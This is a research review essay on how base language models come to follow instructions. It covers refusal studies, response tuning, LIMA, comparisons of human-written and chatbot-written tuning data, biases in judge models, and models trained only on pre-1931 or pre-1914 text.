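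This test without examples does not include a model with a known cutoff before November 2022. Llama 3.1's data runs to December 2023, and Mistral has not published a cutoff date for v0.2. Strong scores from these two models on this test could come from human forums, chatbot transcripts or instruction data that the developers added. The closest comparison for Llama 2 is the template result of 3.05 and 3.70 out of 5, which used a different scale and different questions.

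Zhao and colleagues also took the three examples apart, which shows what the models used them for:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers swapped between the questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Including three answers without their questions in the prompt helped almost as much as including the complete examples. The models could apparently already relate answers to questions, and used the prompt mainly to determine what kind of text to write. Swapping the answers hurt performance more than leaving out the examples, so the models were also sensitive to whether answers matched their questions. We don't know where they learned this, because neither model's training corpus is known to be free of chatbot text.

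### Refusals in older and newer base models

Refusing differs from following an instruction, but it is easier to trace because chatbots refuse in a recognizable style. Many researchers assumed that only tuning could produce such refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests each, labeling the user's and assistant's turns. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

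On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Their tuned versions refused 90% and 3%, respectively. The base models were therefore distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones rather than apologizing indiscriminately.

Two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its tuned version gave long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues note that another team had already seen refusals from the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data is similarly old. In the comments under the post, they add that Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, refused 13%.

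Models from the two eras differ more in how they refuse than in how often. We would expect this if human writing taught models that people turn down bad requests, and chatbot text later taught them the wording. Three models are only weak evidence for that explanation, though. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, which may explain its bluntness. The exact refusal rates are not very reliable, because small changes to the prompt can change a base model's behavior considerably.

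Commenters on the post offered other explanations for the newer models. One suspected that Qwen 1.5's pretraining had included instruction data, as Qwen2's did. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining corpus to reduce unsafe text. Having fewer passages in which someone complies with a harmful request makes refusal relatively more likely, even without added refusals. The commenter who proposed this withdrew it as the main explanation after considering LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and added data could explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

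LLaMA 1's refusals need a separate explanation. One suggestion was that "Sorry, I can't help with that" is common on the internet, often because the writer doesn't know the answer. Another was that the label "assistant" matters, and one commenter remarked that a model would predict fewer scruples from a character labeled "henchman". Both explanations rely only on human writing and fit the view that a base model first infers what kind of text it is in and then continues it.

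### Newer base models and the tests they trained for

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) made a much larger comparison of eras, dividing 53 base models into those trained before and after November 2023. They chose the date because developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining from late 2023 onwards. They tested the models on exam-style questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

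Newer models often have more computation behind them, so a raw comparison would be unfair. The study fits this equation instead:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, and C is its pretraining computation. Accuracy stays at the level of random guessing, r, until log C passes the threshold c_e, and then rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

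The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared. In the version published in 2025, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models and found that the newer ones initially led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the gap on each test was about half a point and not statistically significant.

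The researchers also reproduced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only the older models on the same material. The tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the untuned versions, close to the lead that newer models had held. Another experiment changed the format of the MMLU questions. The usual prompt lists four options with letters and asks for a letter, while a cloze test shows only the question and checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. Newer models led by 6.8 points with lettered options, but by only 0.8 points with the cloze test, which was too small to be significant. They had little more knowledge than older models trained with the same amount of computation, but had more training on the lettered format.

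The same could happen with instructions. Newer base models might answer more bare requests than older ones, but that difference might disappear once every model had the same tuning.

But the study bears on instruction following only by analogy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out IFEval because it tests instruction following and their models were base models. Choosing the right letter is a much narrower skill than doing whatever a user asks. The study also separates older from newer models by when they were trained, not by when their data ends, and it draws the line a year after ChatGPT's release. Skywork 13B, trained in October 2023, therefore counts as an older model, though its data could well include chatbot transcripts.

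The practices behind the newer models' lead don't necessarily involve chatbots, either. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by checking benchmark scores, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some existing datasets to look more like question answering. Both practices could raise scores without any assistant transcripts. The tuning that closed the gap also made three passes through hundreds of thousands of examples, while LIMA used only 1,000. A difference that survives light tuning might still vanish after such heavy tuning, because heavy tuning teaches both groups of models the task from scratch.

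Tuning did not always close the gap. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it only reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. The researchers think their tuning questions were a poor match because most had four options. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. In the same way, a small tuning set for instruction following could favor whichever model had already seen similar requests.

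### What a comparison of eras cannot separate

The same study gives a reason not to read too much into dates. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This gap also vanished after the common tuning. The language and date splits overlap, but several Chinese-English models were in the older group and several English ones in the newer. The gap more plausibly arose because some developers trained for the tests earlier than others did, and the Chinese text itself is unlikely to be the cause. If so, splitting the models by any trait those developers share will show an apparent effect.

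Size and token count are the easiest differences to measure. LLaMA 1 7B was trained on 1 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²² operations for LLaMA 1 7B and 7 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, about 17 times as many. If Llama 3 8B answers more requests, better prediction alone might be the reason.

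Llama 2 70B took about as much computation to train as Llama 3 8B, because it has many more parameters but saw far fewer tokens. With URIAL, Llama 2 70B scored 7.61 on first questions and the newer Llama 3 8B scored 6.84. Even with computation matched, this difference does not show that chatbot text makes models worse at following instructions, because Llama 2 70B is almost nine times larger and large models may make better use of examples.

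Filtering and midtraining are harder to correct for because developers seldom publish enough detail to quantify either. Both changed during the same years that chatbot text was spreading across the web. If a 2024 base model answers a bare request that a 2021 model would not, the cause could be scraped chatbot text, a new filter or added data such as FLAN. Comparing more models won't help if these changes keep occurring together. Comparing a series of models that differ only in their cutoff date removes many of these differences.

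## Does fine-tuning need instructions at all, and does it matter who wrote the answers?

A base model can learn to answer requests from fine-tuning data that contains no requests. Training on about a thousand answers with the questions deleted works nearly as well as ordinary instruction tuning, even in Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends before ChatGPT's release. Models tuned on chatbots' answers often score higher than those tuned on human-written answers, but much of that lead probably comes from biases in the models that score them.

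### LIMA: a thousand examples written by people

Zhou and colleagues took most of LIMA's 1,000 examples from public websites and wrote the rest themselves.

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | 274 |
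| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |

People wrote LIMA's answers, but in a style close to a chatbot's and unlike typical human dialogue. The researchers didn't take answers from Reddit's general question forum because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. They wrote 200 answers themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that this format helped.

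LIMA's base model was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT. So LIMA is a fair test of whether human writing is enough to make an assistant, provided that some of the writers know what an assistant should sound like.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of five other systems. The most useful comparison is with Alpaca 65B, which the researchers made by tuning the same base model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The workers preferred LIMA more often, despite its far smaller tuning set. They also judged LIMA at least as good as GPT-4 on 43% of prompts and at least as good as Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 58%. The researchers graded 50 responses themselves and found that 44 met the request, as did 80% of responses to 20 prompts unlike anything in the tuning data. These results show that a thousand examples were enough,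 but not how much the model could already do without them, because none of the comparisons includes the untuned base model.

Multi-turn conversation took even less data. LIMA's training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations, 20 of them edited from Stack Exchange comment threads, the retrained model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach conversation from scratch, so the base model had probably learned most of it already.

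To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA model on different sets and had ChatGPT grade its responses from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples from each source, the model scored higher when tuned on Stack Exchange than on wikiHow, perhaps because every wikiHow title asks how to do something. Tuning on Stack Exchange answers that passed the researchers' filters raised the score by half a point over unfiltered ones. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples did not improve it further.

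The researchers attribute the half-point gain to quality, but their filters also removed short answers and answers in the first person. The remaining answers were longer on average and more like a chatbot's, and a chatbot did the grading. Some of the gain could therefore come from style rather than quality.

### Response tuning, step by step

LIMA still showed the model which answer belonged to which question. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether it needed to. For k examples, ordinary instruction tuning minimizes

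(1/k) Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Response tuning replaces each instruction with an empty string:

(1/k) Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

Each training example has a marker for the user's turn with nothing after it, then a marker for the assistant's turn, then an answer. An and colleagues also leave out the user's marker. The model can learn from these examples how answers tend to begin, how long they run and when they stop, but not that a question about omelettes calls for an answer about omelettes. After training, the researchers put a real request between the markers and let the model continue.

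Hewitt and colleagues tuned two base models using LIMA's examples, including the 30 conversations. They used AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate to compare each tuned model with the same base model tuned on the full pairs. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Tuning | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B, February 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |

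The judge's stylistic bias should affect this comparison less than it usually affects AlpacaEval results, because the response-tuned and instruction-tuned models learned their style from the same answers. Most of the gain from instruction tuning did not depend on seeing the instructions.

Two features of the data might have revealed the link between instructions and answers. The markers contained the words "user" and "assistant", which a base model could associate with answering. When the researchers replaced those words with the letters A and B and repeated the experiment on Llama 2, the win rate was only slightly lower, at 41.8%. Some answers also begin by restating the question, so a model trained on answers alone would still see a version of the question followed by its answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 such answers among the 1,030 and rewrite them without the restatement.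 After this change, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, compared with 43.7% before, though results varied more between training runs.

If the base models already knew which answers fitted which questions, why did they so rarely answer? Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question:

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

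Untuned Llama 2 ranked a good answer above an irrelevant one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can therefore rank the two answers correctly while giving both a lower probability than, say, another question. Tuning on answers raises the probability of answers in general, and the model's existing ranking then favors a suitable one.

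The ranking test is easy, however. A model could pass it by matching topics, such as an answer about eggs with a question about omelettes, without understanding the question. The test also compares the probabilities of whole answers, and longer texts are usually less probable, so a short irrelevant answer can beat a long relevant one. That may be why even the tuned models score far below 100%.

### Human ratings of response-tuned models

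An and colleagues had three undergraduates judge whether models gave acceptable responses to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The models were tuned on one of three datasets: LIMA, the human-written Dolly (15,000 examples), or a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4 (52,000 examples). The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses for models tuned on instruction-answer pairs and for models tuned on answers alone.

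| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 99 / 97 | 96 / 87 | 93 / 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 98 / 96 | 98 / 84 | 95 / 92 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4 | 99 / 95 | 96 / 89 | 96 / 96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 92 / 87 | 93 / 81 | 86 / 83 |

A jump from about 5% to 80% or more is too large for a quirk of the judge model to explain. Deleting the questions lowers scores by 7 to 14 points for Dolly and by at most 6 for the other two sets. People wrote both Dolly and LIMA, so authorship probably doesn't explain the difference. LIMA's answers are in a consistent assistant style, which may make it clearer what kind of text the model should produce.

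Including the instructions in training did make models more precise. On InfoBench, a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 36% of the requirements before tuning, 69% after tuning on Alpaca's answers alone and 77% after tuning on the instructions and answers together. In one example, the task was to write exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model tuned only on answers put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

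Neither method added knowledge. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9% before tuning, 56.2% after tuning on Alpaca's instruction-answer pairs, and 54.1% after tuning on its answers alone.

Refusals are a harder test, because the model has to decide which requests to refuse. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 LIMA answers and tuned Gemma 2 9B on the text without any requests. The model refused 72% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for a model tuned only on the LIMA answers. Its refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous was 20%, up only slightly from 14%. The training refusals usually explained what was wrong with the request, which must have helped. Results varied across models, and Mistral refused only 41% of unsafe requests after tuning on the same mixture.

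In the experiment most relevant to web text, researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from news articles instead of answers. GPT-4o had first tidied the passages and given them a friendlier tone. GPT-4 scored the tuned model's helpfulness at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.01 for the untuned model and 3.80 for a model tuned on LIMA's answers. When asked how bees make honey, the news-tuned model gave a short, sensible explanation.

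This result supports the worry that chatbot essays posted without their prompts could push a model towards answering. But the researchers report no test on the original news text, so the effect might come from any clear expository prose and have little to do with GPT-4o's edits. They also put the assistant marker before each passage, and blog posts have no such marker.

### Tuning on poems, recipes and chess

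Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the model needs at least a range of good answers to imitate. They tuned the same two base models on one narrow task at a time, then compared their responses to general requests with those of LIMA-tuned versions.

| Tuning data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems and solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
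| Poems, given their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code, given a short description | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes, given the name of a dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games, given the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, but its results table assigns that figure to school maths.

Except for the chess models, the tuned models did more than repeat the task they had practiced. Asked how US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model started with a hyphen, as if listing ingredients, and then discussed the states. The maths-tuned model usually answered general questions in ordinary prose, then added four hash signs and a number, which is how solutions end in its training data. It used the full maths format only for requests that closely resembled maths problems.

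Single-task tuning is weaker evidence than response tuning in one respect, because each example pairs a request with its fulfillment. A model trained only to write poems on request has still seen the general form of following an instruction. On the other hand, the win rates may understate these models' ability, because they were compared with a model tuned on assistant-style answers, using a judge that favors such answers.

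The chess-tuned models nearly always produced more chess. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because games begin with so few different moves that the model learns to give those moves very high probability. It may also matter that two ratings look nothing like a request in English.

The researchers then dispensed with training altogether and wrote three rules by hand. The rules give each possible next token w a probability, which a program multiplies by the base model's own:

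p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. Another lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the probabilities of "I", "We" and "should", which the base model often used at the start of refusals when it should have answered.

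With these rules, Llama 2's win rate against its LIMA-tuned version was 24.4%, about the same as the best single-task result. Removing any one rule cut it to between 10% and 16%. The rules don't specify which answers suit which requests, so that information must come from the base model. Because the rules mostly suppress rambling, repetition and evasion, they also fit the idea that a base model spreads its probability over many kinds of continuation.

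But the rules favor a chatbot's register. Seven of the 15 tokens become more likely, including list markers, heading signs, line breaks and the exclamation point, which the researchers added "for positivity". They also adjusted the rules by trial and error on a separate set of prompts. They consider only one of the paper's three sample responses a really good answer. The 24.4% therefore shows that Llama 2 needs little change to produce answers, but it is not a pure measure of instruction following.

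### Whether chatbot transcripts could explain these results

The base models differ in how likely they are to have seen chatbot text.

| Base model | Pretraining data ends | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 65B | before ChatGPT's release | LIMA |
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | Hewitt and colleagues |
| OLMo 7B, February 2024 version | unclear, but released after ChatGPT | both response-tuning studies |
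| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | An and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | unpublished | An and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | unclear, but released after ChatGPT | An and colleagues |

ChatGPT transcripts cannot explain the results for LLaMA 1 or Llama 2. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that nobody outside Meta can be sure Llama 2's developers didn't add instruction data on purpose. They therefore included OLMo, whose developers, unlike those of OLMo 2, said they had not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining.

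OLMo could still have been trained on some chatbot conversations from the web, but Llama 2 could not have been trained on ChatGPT's. Hidden instruction data is a concern only for Llama 2. Their response-tuned versions won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons, and it would be quite a coincidence if hidden instruction data had produced one figure and scraped transcripts the other. The simpler explanation is that both models learned from human writing how to match answers to requests.

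The other four models support this conclusion less directly. An and colleagues argue that text in their chat format cannot have been common in pretraining, because the untuned models rarely responded to it properly. This argument rules out only conversations with similar markers. The developers of Olmo 3 stripped the markers from the conversations they added. A model trained on such data could have learned a great deal from chatbots and still do badly with an unfamiliar format. An and colleagues also tested response tuning on OLMo 7B, where it won 37% of comparisons with instruction tuning.

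Even in the Llama 2 experiment, the tuning data came from people imitating an assistant. A tuning set made from historical books would avoid that influence too.

### Human answers against chatbot answers

Early fine-tuning datasets differed in who wrote them. People wrote both the requests and the answers in Dolly, OpenAssistant and No Robots, while an OpenAI model wrote both in Alpaca. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users chose to share, in which people wrote the requests and ChatGPT wrote the answers.

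In 2023 and early 2024, human-written data could still give better results than model-written data. LIMA beat the original Alpaca in both human and GPT-4 evaluations. *Under the Surface* (2024) controlled for size by tuning Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of four sets. The two human-written sets, Dolly and Super-Natural Instructions, scored higher than the two model-written sets, one of which was a cleaned version of Alpaca. The test used 1,000 examples from FLAN, which gave Super-Natural Instructions an advantage because it has much the same kind of task. Dolly had less of this advantage.

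Public leaderboards are less informative. On the leaderboard in *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model tuned on OpenAssistant scored 5.1%, one tuned on Dolly 8.6%, and Vicuna 13B, which was tuned on ShareGPT, 17.4%. But the OpenAssistant model is built on Pythia and Vicuna on the much stronger Llama 2, so the ranking is weak evidence about the tuning data.

Chatbots wrote better tuning data as they improved. In the human ratings by An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave excellent responses 97% of the time after tuning on Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, and 91% of the time after tuning on either Dolly or LIMA. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tuned the same model on real users' requests to chatbots, with answers from different chatbots. With the best of the answers that chatbots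 had originally given in 2023, the model scored 4.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench. With answers from Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, it scored 6.82. A finding that chatbots write better or worse tuning data than people may therefore hold only for the chatbots in the study.

Ma and colleagues were mainly interested in who writes the requests. They compared their data with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes the requests as well as the answers. With the same model answering and the same number of examples, human requests gave higher scores:

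| Answers written by | Examples | Model's requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

This is good evidence that people's requests are useful, perhaps because they are more varied or closer to the test questions. But a chatbot wrote every answer, so it doesn't compare people's answers with a chatbot's. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) includes Dolly's human answers as a control alongside answers from models of different sizes. However, its target models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison shows how a finished assistant changes rather than how a base model becomes one.

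### The judges' taste for chatbot style

A model tuned on chatbots' answers sounds like a chatbot, and judge models seem to rate that style highly. Lyu and colleagues had four judge models compare answers from other models with answers written by people, and all four strongly favored the models' answers. They suspect that style is the reason. However, they collected human preferences only between pairs of model answers, so their data do not show whether people would have disagreed with the judges.

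The human answers contained useful information, even though the model judges would have marked them down if they had been candidates in the comparison. When Llama 3.1 70B was given a human answer as a reference while comparing two model answers, its agreement with human raters rose from 66.2% to 67.9%. GPT-4's agreement rose from 59.4% to 62.6%. Human answers also helped the judges more than answers by GPT-4 Turbo did.

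When judges prefer chatbots' answers without labels, they seem to be responding to something in the text rather than to machine authorship itself. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of labeled answers. Both tended to favor answers labeled as human over those labeled as a language model's.

Formatting may be one reason model judges and people prefer different answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five judge models chose between formatted and plain versions of 30 responses. Four of the five models chose the formatted version more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. These figures are rough because there were only two human readers, one of them the paper's first author. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references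 also swayed human judges.

An and colleagues' data show only weak signs of a similar disagreement. Among models tuned on pairs, human raters found responses acceptable more often with Dolly than with LIMA on three of the four base models, and equally often on the fourth. GPT-4 gave the LIMA-tuned models higher average scores on all four, perhaps because it rewarded LIMA's assistant style more than the human raters did. But the two evaluations used different prompts, and GPT-4's average included marks for depth and engagement. Among models tuned on answers alone, the human raters also put LIMA ahead on three base models and level with Dolly on the fourth, so the disagreement disappears.

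An and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the style of the answers and keeping the questions. They had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite the answers in each tuning set to be clearer, better organized and friendlier, then had GPT-4 compare models tuned on the new and old versions. Models tuned on the rewritten answers won 60% to 70% of the time for Dolly and 60% to 64% for LIMA, but only 52% to 56% for Alpaca, whose original answers GPT-4 had written. The content of the rewritten Dolly and LIMA answers still came largely from people, so style accounts for much of the gain, although a rewrite can also fix mistakes or add a missing step.

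### Whether chatbots' answers also teach better

Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, had more than 50 models respond to the same large set of real users' prompts. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from one answering model at a time. The results for six of the answering models show how a judge's ratings compare with a score that a program computes. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages.

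| Model that wrote the answers | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | IFEval | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 32 |

Fine-tuning on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B gave nearly twice the AlpacaEval score of fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but no better score on IFEval, where the margin of error is about 4 points. Jamba's answers came second on AlpacaEval and last on IFEval. A high win rate with a judge model is therefore a poor guide to whether a model obeys explicit constraints. Knowledge, as measured by MMLU Pro, hardly changed with the source of the answers.

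The tuned models also copied their sources' formatting. In 80 responses, Qwen 2.5 72B used bold type 741 times, and the model tuned on its answers used it 808 times. Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times, and the model tuned on its answers used it 331 times. Feuer and Hegde conclude that models readily inherit clarity, comprehensiveness and tone from their tuning data, but not general knowledge. In the few cases where the judge reversed its usual preference for Qwen's style, it mostly cited factual accuracy.

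A judge's taste cannot explain all of the differences, however, because IFEval doesn't use a judge and its scores still ranged from 26% to 38% depending on which model wrote the answers. Answers from some models therefore do teach instruction following better than answers from others. Feuer and Hegde did not include human answers, so their results don't show how those would compare.

On reasoning tasks, the answers of language models often do teach better than people's. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports this finding and argues that extra detail is not the whole reason, since more detailed answers did not always give better results. Its explanation is familiarity, which researchers usually measure with perplexity. For an answer of n tokens,

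perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Low perplexity means that the model assigns high probability to an answer. If the answer is in a style the model already tends to produce, fine-tuning can concentrate on the task without also teaching a new style. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of this, because some low-perplexity answers are in a style the model would almost never produce. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) therefore shows the model examples of its own answers before measuring the perplexity of a new one.

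Familiarity would also explain why the best chatbot does not always produce the best training answers. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) tuned five base models on answers from many others. Larger models did not reliably produce better tuning data than medium-sized models from the same family. Base models improved more when the answers came from models in their own family, and markedly when they came from their own instruction-tuned versions. Feuer and Hegde found the same within-family advantage in a smaller test.

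How predictable an answer is to a base model depends on its pretraining data, which complicates any comparison between human and chatbot answers. Chatbot answers should be more predictable to a model pretrained on many chatbot transcripts than to Llama 2, which was pretrained on none of ChatGPT's. Some of the advantage that chatbot answers have in recent tuning experiments may therefore come from chatbot text already in the pretraining data.

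## Can models trained only on old text be made to follow instructions?

Models trained only on text from before 1931, or even before 1914, can learn to answer questions. But so far they follow detailed instructions poorly, and modern chatbots helped tune the main ones, so they do not yet show that old human writing is enough to make an assistant. The result is clearer in series of models with yearly training cutoffs, where models with cutoffs before ChatGPT's release follow instructions about as well as those with later cutoffs after the same kind of tuning.

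A vintage model whose training text ends in 1930 is a stricter test of what instruction following requires than Llama 2. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, so it predates ChatGPT but includes Stack Exchange, Reddit and FAQs from the web. The older text has none of these, and its requests and replies are in catechisms, court records, letters, cookbooks and the dialogue of novels. If a model trained on this text can become an assistant, then neither ChatGPT output nor online forums are essential for instruction following.

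### talkie's three stages of tuning

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. When they released talkie in April 2026, it was the largest vintage model they knew of.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The two did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Bad scans probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary software's transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained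 on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%.

Existing instruction data would have taught talkie modern facts, style and ideas of what an assistant should be. For the first stage of tuning, Levine and colleagues therefore drew instruction-response pairs from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and fable collections. Such books are already close to a request-and-reply form. For example, the name of a dish can serve as the request and its recipe as the response, much as LIMA used the titles of wikiHow articles as requests. People wrote the substance of these responses long before chatbots existed.

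The second stage was preference training. The team generated prompts for tasks such as summarizing a document or continuing a conversation, and talkie wrote responses to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged which responses were better. The method, direct preference optimization, takes a request x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and minimises

−log σ( β · [ log (p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − log (p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

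Here p is the model in training, and p₀ is a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it was when the stage began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the reference copy.

Claude writes none of the text that talkie learns from in this stage. It chooses between pairs of responses, and each choice carries at most one bit of information. But Claude makes every choice, so the effect of its preferences accumulates. An earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles" after this stage, although its pretraining text was supposed to end in 1930. It had picked up the register of a modern chatbot through the judge's preferences alone.

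In the third stage, Levine and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 talk with talkie, kept the better conversations and fine-tuned talkie on them to fix its remaining conversational problems. Modern text now entered the tuning data directly, since Claude wrote one side of each conversation.

Only the first stage used human text, so it matters most for the question of sources, but almost nothing is known about the model at the end of that stage. During the second stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The order of the stages suggests that the second started from the model produced by the first. If so, talkie scored roughly 2.0 after training on cookbooks and etiquette manuals.

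That number is hard to interpret because Levine and colleagues give no rating for the base model, so the first stage might have raised the score a great deal or hardly at all. Claude, the judge, also supplied the training signal. Testing on held-out prompts shows that talkie did not merely memorize the training prompts, but the higher rating may partly reflect how well it learned to write answers that Claude rates highly.

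If talkie and its twin had both gone through only the first stage, comparing them would show how much a modern corpus adds. The project's page of released models, talkie-lm, has an instruction-tuned version of talkie but only a base version of the twin.

### TypewriterLM and the word-level constraint

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern language out of the tuning. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, making about 2.6 passes through the text. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of the corpus.

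A few sources in the corpus are also mainly people speaking to each other. British parliamentary debates supply 193 million tokens, proceedings of the Old Bailey criminal court 39 million, and a collection of early English dialogues less than 1 million. Together they make up 0.43% of the corpus. The books must contain far more dialogue, in novels, plays and catechisms, but nobody has counted it. The closest modern comparison is the 5% to 16% of web text that consists of tutorials, forums, FAQs and looser conversation.

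To make tuning data, Luo and colleagues start with a passage p from an old document. A generator composes a response from the passage, and a program then checks every word. If V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou", the program accepts a response y only if

every word of y belongs to V(p) ∪ A

Numerals must also appear in the passage. The check allows small changes in word form and corrections of scanning errors, as long as the result can still be traced to the source.

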